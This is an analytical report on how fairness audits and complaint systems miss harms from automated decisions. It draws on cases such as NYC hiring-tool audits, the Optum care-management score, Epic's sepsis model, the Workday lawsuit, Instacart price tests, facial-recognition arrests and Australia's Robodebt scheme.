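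Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used data from a large US census survey to simulate audits that compare several versions of a model and recommend one. Hiding some people's race and sex changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, while repeating the audit with complete data and a different random starting point changed it in 53.8%. Missing data therefore may not explain every unstable result. But the experiment doesn't establish that missing data matters little in real audits, because Tomar hid the labels only while building and adjusting the models and used all of them to measure the results, which a New York auditor cannot do.

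Some auditors and vendors claim much more than their data can support. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of the people assessed. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything.

### Invented applicants and omitted groups

The law lets an auditor use test data when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful audit, but it sets no standard for that data. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used records of real applicants, and the rest didn't make clear which they used. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, according to Gerchick and colleagues, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Random numbers give everyone the same chance of a high score, so in a large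 sample the impact ratios will be close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

The law also lets auditors skip the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This often excluded Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants, and it could exclude many more people. In the census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino present, New York City has 129,450 women of two or more races, but they make up only 1.83% of its population. If an applicant pool had the same makeup as the city, an auditor could leave these women out of the comparison by race and sex combined.

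Some limit of this kind makes statistical sense. In a group of ten applicants, one more selection changes the rate by ten percentage points, so a low ratio may be due to chance. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company Eticas sells audits, want the city to scrap the 2% rule, but scrapping it would produce many unreliable ratios. Combining several years of applicants for the smallest groups might work better, though it would be slow to detect a new problem.

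### Results that cancel out

Auditors may also combine the records of several employers that use the same tool. This gives them larger numbers, but it can erase a large disparity. Suppose two employers each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 (women) |
| Employer 2 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 (men) |
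| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1 |

Both employers could publish the combined ratio of 1, even though each selects one sex at twice the rate of the other. Employer 2's preference for women doesn't help a woman whom employer 1 rejected unless she also applies to employer 2. The same tool could plausibly favor men at one employer and women at another because employers hire for different jobs and choose different cut-off scores.

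Gerchick and colleagues found that it was often impossible to tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. Different companies had posted audits with identical results, including audits of the vendor HireVue's interview tools published by JetBlue, Pfizer and others. Pooling data across employers could explain the duplicates, but the researchers couldn't confirm this.

Using the median for scoring tools creates a similar problem within a single employer. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 top scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33. Only the first ratio has to appear in the audit.

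Totals can also hide gaps in a real organisation. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, from 2017 to 2022. Staff search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and draw up shortlists for employers. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those who got jobs, a difference that was not statistically significant. But among candidates for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 a year, 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men reached the shortlist, a ratio of 0.786. The ratio was 0.758 for full-time jobs, and there was no such gap for part-time and low-paid jobs.

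Galdón-Clavell's claim that a New York audit would have found this system non-discriminatory is a little too strong, because the law requires auditors to examine what the tool does, not to give a verdict. In the Barcelona data, a quarter of the records don't give the candidate's gender, and none give qualifications. The agency also keeps no record of the search terms its staff use and can't see how the platform ranks people. Nobody can therefore tell whether the platform, the staff or the mix of candidates produced the disparities. The disparities are now on record, but no one has yet met the second condition for registering a harm, which is to tie them to the software.

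### Predicting cost in place of illness

A review can also miss harm when a system predicts the wrong thing. Developers often can't measure what their customers care about, so they train the system on a proxy target, something measurable that stands in for it. A reviewer who checks the predictions against the same proxy won't discover that it differs from what the customers care about.

The classic case involves the risk scores that American health systems use to pick out patients with complex needs for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues studied one widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, sold the score, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*. At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the care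 programme, and the hospital referred those above the 55th for further consideration, according to lecture slides on the study from MIT OpenCourseWare.

The researchers had the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later health; reviewers seldom get all three. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 white patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that, among patients the score rated as very high risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

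The developer trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores. Black patients also had greater needs than white patients whose care cost the same, because more of the money spent on them went to emergencies such as complications of diabetes. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

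An impact ratio would have made white patients look disadvantaged. Black patients were about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected for help, so the score selected white patients at a lower rate, with an impact ratio of roughly 0.65. A test of how well the score predicted cost would also have missed the problem, since the developer had designed it to predict cost. The hospital could find the harm only by comparing the scores with how ill patients were, and it already had the records to do so.

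The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, or by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. Most of the disparity therefore came from the choice of target, which the developer could change. The patient records date from 2013 to 2015, so the case is better evidence of how a proxy can fail than of how today's products behave.

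### A sepsis warning and two definitions of sepsis

A supplier and a hospital can also correctly measure the same system against different definitions of the outcome. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients do better if treatment starts early. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

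Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a patient who develops the condition a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study of 38,455 hospital stays, reported 0.63. At the alert threshold examined in the study, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

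Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*), but the disagreement was largely about definitions. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. The model may also have had an unfair advantage in Epic's own tests because it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can appear to predict sepsis when it is partly following the doctor's suspicion.

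Later studies mostly agree with Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average of 0.65, with individual sites between 0.54 and 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes a wider range of 0.47 to 0.83 when further studies are included, so the model did do well in some places. Suppliers' figures are also sometimes close to outside results. For Epic's index of which patients are about to get worse, Patel and colleagues found 0.79, against 0.80 in the company's own data, but for its end-of-life index they found 0.76 against 0.89.

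Epic has since changed the target. Hospitals train the second version, released in 2022, on their own patients using a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it beat the old version at every site. This large improvement makes the 2021 result out of date for hospitals that have switched, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

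The new evaluation also misses some cases, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. They count a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model raised no alarm and the doctors also missed the infection, the patient isn't counted as a failure. The UK's welfare department has the same problem when it treats every refused payment as a correct fraud referral. Wong and colleagues also had to exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

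An alert system's measured accuracy also depends on what is counted. At Michigan, 13% of patients flagged during a hospital stay had sepsis. But staff would have to check 69 separate alerts to find one that was followed by sepsis within four hours. The first figure is useful to a hospital that wants a watch list, while the second is closer to what a nurse answering alarms experiences. A hospital that looks only at the first could expect its nurses to heed the alarms for much longer than they will.

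### People who fall between the categories

The same arithmetic that hid two employers' preferences can also hide disparities between groups defined by both race and sex. Suppose one employer selects 60 of 100 white men, 30 of 100 white women, 30 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. Men and women have the same selection rate, and so do Black and white applicants. But white women and Black men are selected at half the rate of the other two groups, an impact ratio of 0.5. Researchers call this kind of disadvantage intersectional because it affects people who belong to a particular combination of categories.

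Local Law 144 would catch this example, since it requires auditors to check combinations of sex and race. It doesn't require them to look at age or disability. In Barcelona, the largest gap between men and women was among candidates aged 46 to 55, where 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women reached the shortlist. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a paper on AI in hiring, reviews studies in which people with several marginalised identities did worse than people with one, and notes that researchers have paid too little attention to disability.

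Recent tests of one trait at a time have had more reassuring results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) had 14 large language models screen pairs of matched applications that differed in the applicant's apparent race or gender. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and the 2026 models had no measurable racial gap. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes another study, with 30,384 evaluations, that found almost no effect of race or gender overall and small effects in some combinations of model and context. These results don't support the assumption that every current model has a large bias against the same groups. But a small average gap can hide a larger one for a particular subgroup, as the Barcelona totals illustrate.

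Medical evaluations have often been no better at this. Wong and colleagues checked the new sepsis model separately by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major deviation. In the study of the care-management score, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) put everyone who identified as Black in one group, whatever other identities they reported. They acknowledged that this prevented them from studying people with more than one racial identity.

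Reviews can miss whole areas of life. Laws on AI bias name particular uses such as hiring and education, but people now also let AI agents shop, book travel and send messages for them. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 506 everyday situations, such as ordering lunch or caring for a feverish child, in which a language model's choices differed significantly when it played people of different races, gender identities or political views. The count doesn't measure how common such bias is, because the researchers searched for these gaps and rewrote situations that didn't produce one. Different choices in a simulation also aren't necessarily harms.

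Their follow-up, which asked 500 people which of these differences most deserved investigation, is more worrying for anyone who relies on human reviewers. In one situation, the simulated women were more likely than the men to set off an outdoor siren on meeting a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as overly fearful, but another thought it was realistic. A reviewer who shares a stereotype may see a disparity that reflects it and not think it worth recording.

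One remedy is to involve people who know the harm from experience. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 16 queer participants examined four types of AI system. They worried, for example, that an ad-funded chatbot could use what people disclose about their identity to show them adverts for conversion therapy, and that image filters could remove drag performers' posts as sexually explicit. An overall accuracy score wouldn't reveal either problem. But the groups had only 30 minutes for their analysis and discussed hypothetical systems, and nobody ran a conventional audit for comparison. The organisers present the workshop as a proof of concept and don't claim to have shown that the method finds more harms than a conventional audit.

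### Why auditors can't simply measure everything

Auditors can fairly reply that every measure leaves something out and that critics can always propose another. Adding measures for smaller subgroups also produces false alarms, because chance has a bigger effect in smaller groups. In Tomar's simulations, when a method narrowed the gap between races or between the sexes, it made an intersectional measure worse 69.9% of the time, but rerunning an unadjusted model produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time. Almost all of the difference came from one method, which sets a different cut-off for each group. That method lowered overall accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. An auditor who reported only the narrower gap would have recorded a success, whereas one who also checked overall accuracy would have rejected the method in nearly every case.

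So the number of measures matters less than whether they fit the decision that affects people. Many of the failures described here could have been detected without new data. Employers know their own selection rates and cut-off scores, and the hospital had records of its patients' illnesses. Publishing an employer's own results next to the pooled ones would cost little.

Better access would help auditors find some of the remaining harms. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at least be able to submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs. An auditor could then change one detail of an application and, if the score changed, know that the tool was responsible, which nobody could establish in Barcelona. Local Law 144 doesn't guarantee auditors this access. Such access also wouldn't have been enough to expose the problem with the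 care-management score, because that required information about what happened to patients afterwards.

Where such information doesn't exist, someone has to collect it. A hospital can't reexamine every patient its sepsis model never flagged, but doctors could read the notes of a few hundred, chosen at random, and look for untreated infections.

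## Harms that the affected person cannot recognise

When few people complain about a system, organisations often conclude that it does little harm. That follows only if most people who suffer a harm notice it, connect it with the system, complain, and reach an office that records the complaint. Comparing harm between two groups by their complaints also requires people in both groups to be about equally likely to complain when a system harms them.

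### From injury to complaint

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980), described three steps that lead from an injury the person has not noticed to a legal dispute. In *naming*, the person comes to see the experience as harmful. In *blaming*, they hold someone else at fault, which turns the injury into a grievance. In *claiming*, they tell whoever they blame and ask for a remedy. A dispute begins if the request is refused.

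Two of their examples come from health. Some people who live downwind of a nuclear test site have cancer and don't know it. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take trouble breathing after ten years for granted. People could claim compensation for asbestosis only after the workers came to see their condition as a problem.

Real cases are less orderly than this. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, an analysis of 572 articles that apply or cite the framework, describes a process in which people can move back and forth, and stresses that institutions, politics, culture and other people help decide which problems go further. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) pointed out that the early steps are hard to measure because many injuries that nobody perceives have no hope of being recorded. A survey of people's grievances will therefore miss some of the same harms as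 a complaints office.

When an automated system is involved, a person generally needs to know four things to make a useful complaint:

- An organisation used a system in the decision.
- The result would have been different without the system, or if it had worked properly.
- Other people have had the same experience.
- Some office has the job of dealing with it.

People can complain without knowing all of this, as when an angry applicant writes to an employer on a hunch. But a complaint about rudeness or a long silence won't link the harm to the system. Knowing what happened to other people matters because a single bad result is usually easy to explain in some other way.

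### When people lack the words

Someone may know what happened to them and still not know what to call it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker named this hermeneutical injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). In a passage that the law and computing research project COHUBICOL quotes, she defines it as having "some significant area of one's social experience obscured from collective understanding". She attributes this to marginalisation, in which some groups have had less say than others in forming the concepts that everyone uses.

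One of Fricker's examples is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she didn't know how to describe what had happened and said she had left for personal reasons. Her claim failed. Wood later met other women with similar stories, and the group came up with the term "sexual harassment".

Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (2025), apply the idea to software that sorts people by their data and treats them accordingly. They argue that profiling isolates people, which they call epistemic fragmentation, and that isolated people find it harder to compare experiences and so to develop concepts for new harms. Wood's group could recognise a pattern because its members met and talked. If a website shows a well-paid job to one person and hides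 it from another, neither has any reason to bring it up.

People miss these harms more because of fragmentation than because they lack concepts for them. An older applicant whom software rejects, for example, already has the term "age discrimination" but lacks evidence of it. Missing concepts matter more when a practice is so new that people disagree about what it is, as with the grocery prices described below.

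### How 10,000 injuries become 15 complaints

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a system harms 10,000 people, and that some of them drop out at every step on the way to a recorded complaint:

| Step | Share who continue | People left |
|---|---|---|
| They learn that an organisation used a system | 30% | 3,000 |
| They suspect that the system caused the harm | 20% | 600 |
| They complain | 10% | 60 |
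| The complaint reaches the right office | 25% | 15 |

The shares multiply, so the number of complaints is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.25 = 15$$

None of these shares is absurdly low, and the last one matches the state auditors' test calls in New York, only a quarter of which reached the responsible department. Yet together they produce only one complaint for about every 667 injured people. If every share were twice as large, 10,000 injuries would produce 240 complaints, and 15 complaints would mean that only 625 people had been injured. An office that receives 15 complaints but doesn't know the shares can't tell whether 10,000 people were injured or 625.

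An accountability process that relies on complaints may receive none. If a system harms 1,000 people and each independently has a 0.15% chance of getting a complaint through, the probability that nobody does is $0.9985^{1000}$, or about 22%.

Complaint counts can also be higher for the group that was harmed less. Suppose a system harms 1,000 people in one group, of whom 5% complain, and 5,000 in another, of whom 0.5% complain. A complaints office would receive 50 complaints from the first group and 25 from the second. If it investigates where it receives the most complaints, it will start with the group that has fewer victims. Such a gap in complaint rates is plausible, since people who have little time, speak the language poorly or fear retaliation have more reason to keep quiet.

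Complaints are still useful, but a lack of them is good evidence that a system is working only if people would notice when it failed. If a cash machine kept people's cards, nearly all of them would notice and call the bank, so a week without calls would be good evidence that the machine was working. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence about a score that people don't know they have been given, because few would complain even if it did a lot of harm.

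### Rejected applicants and Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use its hiring platform and that all of them rejected him. Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026) that some rejections allegedly came within hours, which led the plaintiffs to suspect that software was screening applications.

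Mobley could not have learned much from one rejection. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, roughly one for every 13 applications. Someone with that chance each time would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row, so Mobley had good reason to be suspicious. Such a run isn't proof, because some people apply for much more competitive jobs than others, and among so many applicants a few will have very long runs of bad luck.

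Mobley could not see whether Workday's software had scored him. Its Candidate Skills Match feature, which employers can turn on or off, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday acknowledged in court that it can see which customers have enabled its AI features (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). So the company had information that applicants would have needed before they could blame its software.

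That order let other people aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim, but they faced the same problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore had to create a procedure for identifying whom the claim covered, which it set out in its *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025). Applicants listed the employers they had applied to through Workday since September 2020. An independent administrator checked the names against Workday's list of employers that had used the AI features. The lawyers would then ask those employers how the software had rated each person. HR Dive reports that the plaintiffs had wanted applicants to pick employers from a list of all Workday's customers, but Workday objected that this would unfairly harm its customers. The judge accepted that publishing the full list could be prejudicial.

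The number of people with a formal grievance against Workday rose from one to more than 15,000 in about three years, largely because lawyers and a court invited people to join the lawsuit. Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb (2026), a law firm for the plaintiffs, publicised the deadline of March 7, 2026, and the court's plan called for notices on social media. The increase in claims therefore does not show that the harm caused by the software grew in proportion.

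The new number could also be too high. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that no evidence shows its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday also argued that the plaintiffs' statements report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

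If similar applicants did equally well at both sets of employers, that would be good evidence that the AI features didn't cause the rejections. The statements can't show whether they did, because they come from people whom nearly every employer rejected. But they suggest that applicants can't tell from the outcome whether AI contributed to it, which is a problem for both sides.

The court has not found that Workday's tools discriminate. Workday says the tools look only at qualifications and that it tests them to make sure they don't harm protected groups. In June 2026 the judge let most of the amended claims go ahead, including one that the software can reject people over signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in their work history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs want to extend the case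 to a class that could include millions of people, and a hearing is due on March 9, 2027. Even then, it may be hard to establish whether the tools discriminate by age. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyse age.

The court has at least eased one of the four requirements. Applicants who seek an order stopping the practice must show that the system denied them an equal chance to compete and that they intend to apply through it again, but they don't have to prove that they would have got the job. Those who want compensation may still have to show that they were qualified.

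### Prices that shoppers had to compare

An online shopper has no particular reason to think that other shoppers see different prices. In September 2025 the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union tested whether the grocery platform Instacart showed different prices to different shoppers. Volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their baskets at the same time and took screenshots of the prices.

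Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) found more than one price for about 74% of the items it checked. At one Safeway store in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the totals for identical baskets varied by about 7%.

The investigators could use only 193 of the 437 submissions, and the volunteers weren't representative of the American population. The investigators estimated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That is probably too high for most families, because it is roughly the extra a family would pay if it always got the most expensive basket instead of the cheapest. Instacart said it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location. A family could therefore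 have paid more for some things and less for others.

The evidence that shoppers didn't know about the price tests is unusually good, because Instacart advertised this to retailers. The company wrote on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and called the price changes negligible. A check for bias would probably not have exposed the tests either, because the investigators found no meaningful relationship between the prices and shoppers' age, race, gender or income.

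*Instacart to Pay $60 Million in FTC Consumer Protection Case* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports Instacart's objection that the investigators had confused A/B tests, dynamic pricing and surveillance pricing. An A/B test shows different versions of something to different people to see how they respond. Dynamic pricing can raise a price when demand is high, while surveillance pricing uses personal information such as income or shopping history (Fortune, 2025). Instacart said it was running only A/B tests. If so, a shopper who complained about surveillance pricing could have received a truthful denial while still paying 80 cents more for eggs than another customer. Shoppers had no settled name for the practice, so this case supports Milano and Prunkl's argument better than the Workday case does.

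Instacart ended the tests soon after the investigators published their results. It announced in *Ending Item Price Tests on Instacart* that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Prices can still differ between stores, and the company still offers promotions, including ones that brands pay for. Instacart had told the investigators that those brands may use behavioural data to decide on discounts. Shoppers would have to run another comparison to find out whether other people get better offers.

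The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Instacart questions about its pricing tools, according to Reuters. Instacart agreed to pay the FTC $60 million that same month, but for other practices. By January 2026, New York's attorney general was also planning to investigate, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*.

### Arrests that began with a hidden match

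People who are wrongly arrested know that the arrest is a mistake, but they may not know that software picked them out. Typically, an officer runs a picture from a security camera through a facial recognition program, which returns photographs of people who look similar. The officer puts one of these photographs in a photo line-up, and a witness chooses it. In the case file, the police can then attribute the arrest to the witness's identification. Since the program looks for similar faces, an innocent person it selects is also more likely than most to be misidentified by the witness.

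In October 2024 *The Washington Post* reported on police records from 15 states covering more than 1,000 investigations that involved facial recognition. Police had routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Some police reports said only that officers had identified the suspect "through investigative means".

Robert Williams learned by chance that facial recognition had led to his arrest. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, and during questioning a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong, as Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that year. The person who had picked him from the line-up worked in security and had only seen the video of the theft. Under a 2024 settlement between Williams and the city, Detroit police may not arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows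 directly from one.

By January 2025 the *Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches. That count can't include people who were freed or imprisoned without learning that there had been a match.

### Whether notices and explanations are enough

One remedy is to tell people when a system has affected them and give them a right to an explanation. This would have helped in all three cases, but only if people had received the notice, understood it and been able to act on it.

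Many people never receive a notice that an algorithm was used. In New York City, student investigators found notices from only 13 of 391 employers, though others may have sent theirs privately. New York State now requires some companies to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Instacart maintains that its price tests were random. If so, they used no personal data, and the state would presumably not have required the label.

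The label doesn't explain much either. Groundwork Collaborative points out that it doesn't tell shoppers which data the company used or whether the data raised or lowered the price. The group adds that it isn't clear what shoppers could do about it. Many people may not even read such notices. For their study *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for a fictitious social network. Some 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service requiring them to hand over their first-born child. A long contract for a free website is an extreme case, and people probably pay more attention to a letter explaining why they didn't get a loan.

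The Workday lawsuit provides some evidence that people act on a notice. More than 15,000 people joined, although they had to fill in a form and agree that employers could learn their names. The response rate can't be calculated because nobody has published how many eligible people saw the notice. Workday said 1.1 billion applications were rejected in the period, but that figure includes applications from younger people, repeat applications and applications to employers that didn't use the AI features. People who joined also had lawyers ready to represent them, which a notice on a careers page doesn't provide.

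In the invented example, telling all 10,000 people about the system would raise the number of complaints from 15 to 50 if nothing else changed. A specific notice could raise it further by making people more likely to suspect the system. An applicant who learns that software ranked her 212th out of 240 and that nobody read her application has more reason to suspect it than one who learns that the employer "may use automated tools". A right to an explanation on request does less for people who suspect nothing, because they won't ask. In the example, only 600 people suspect the system, and if all of them asked for an explanation and then complained, 150 complaints would reach the right office.

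Explanations work best for mistakes in a person's own file. An explanation could reveal that the software misread the dates of someone's last job, and benefit claimants who receive a letter can at least dispute the decision in it. But an applicant who learns that her match was "low" still doesn't know whether younger people with the same experience got "good". The Instacart volunteers could make that kind of comparison because they had each other's screenshots. A regulator could make it for job applicants by collecting scores and ages from employers, without waiting for a complaint.

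Disclosure may do more good in a criminal case than in hiring, because most job applicants who receive a notice have no lawyer to ask about the other candidates. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled in *State v. Arteaga* that prosecutors had to give the defence details of the facial recognition search that had led police to Francisco Arteaga, including the software's error rates. A defence lawyer can use such details to ask how many other faces the program returned and why the police chose this one.

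## Errors recorded as the affected person's own fault

A woman who gets a letter demanding that she repay $6,500 in benefits knows at once that something has happened to her, unlike a job applicant who never learns that software ranked her. She can complain, and the agency has a detailed file on her. But if the debt is false, the file still lists her as a debtor, so the harm goes unrecorded.

Automated systems in several countries have produced records like this in very large numbers, usually by the following steps:

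1. The system compares two sets of data or calculates a score, and flags a person.
2. The agency writes to say that the person owes money, has committed fraud or doesn't qualify.
3. The person has to disprove this, often with old payslips or bank statements.
4. If the person doesn't reply, the agency treats the finding as confirmed.
5. The agency collects the money and counts it as savings.
6. If the person appeals and wins, the agency corrects that one file and keeps using the system.

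An agency can easily believe that its system performs well if it counts an innocent person who never replies as a successful detection, and whatever she repays as money saved.

### Robodebt: how an average became a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented example because a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on it in 2023. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, ran the scheme from about July 2015 to November 2019. The department took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period in question (called income averaging), and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

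Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,600 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, so her income for the year is $33,800, an average of $1,300 a fortnight. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300 (these rates are invented). She claims only when she has no work, and correctly receives 13 × $500, or $6,500. If her income is averaged, the deduction for each fortnight becomes 0.5 × ($1,300 − $300), or $500, which leaves no benefit. She would then appear never to have been entitled to anything and to owe the full $6,500.

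Averaging can also miss an overpayment. Suppose a man earns $600 in each of 13 fortnights, reports none of it and collects a $500 benefit every fortnight of the year. He is entitled to only $350 in each fortnight he works, so he owes $1,950. His income averages $300 over all 26 fortnights, which is too low to reduce the benefit, so the calculation shows no debt.

Income averaging works for people whose pay is steady. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady pay. Averaging is a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Before Robodebt, staff seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that the result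 was reliable.

In 2014 the department's own analysis showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That percentage doesn't show how large the differences were, but it should have been enough to stop anyone from using averages as proof.

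### Silence as proof

Under the old process, an employee investigated when the computer found a possible overpayment. The automated scheme dropped this step and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from seven years earlier. Scientific American's *The Harm That Data Do* cites reports that the department went from sending 20,000 notices a year to up to 20,000 a week.

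In a 2015 pilot covering 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than officials had assumed when they drew up the budget. Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for the department's most senior official, but a manager stopped them from sending it. People ignore official letters for many reasons besides guilt. The department could have used its legal power to request the missing pay records from employers.

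The number of unanswered letters makes the scheme's published accuracy figures hard to interpret. In early 2017 the department disclosed that about 80% of the first letters it had sent from July to December 2016 had resulted in a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% the error rate, but the department rejected that description. The critics' figure probably understated the errors in one respect, because the 80% included people whose debts were based on averaging. Under a later version of the scheme, about 48% of the people who received a first letter ended up with no debt. Between 52% and 66% of the debts calculated in the three financial years from July 2017 still relied at least partly on averaging.

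*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), gives the final figures. The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them (88%). These recoveries are weak evidence that people accepted the debts, since the government could deduct money from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

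The government had budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion. The Royal Commission put the actual savings at $406 million and the costs at $971 million, a net loss of $565 million.

### Advice and rulings that changed nothing

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, also advised the department that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Officials at Human Services responded by removing words such as "averaging" and "smoothing" from the proposal. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

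In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, looked into the scheme. Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman. It later sent the advice along with newer advice that reached the opposite conclusion, and falsely said that Human Services had adjusted the process to meet its concerns. The Ombudsman's report didn't examine whether the scheme was legal, but both departments later cited it in the scheme's defence. In 2018 Social Services paid an outside law firm for advice on averaging, received a draft and never had it finalised.

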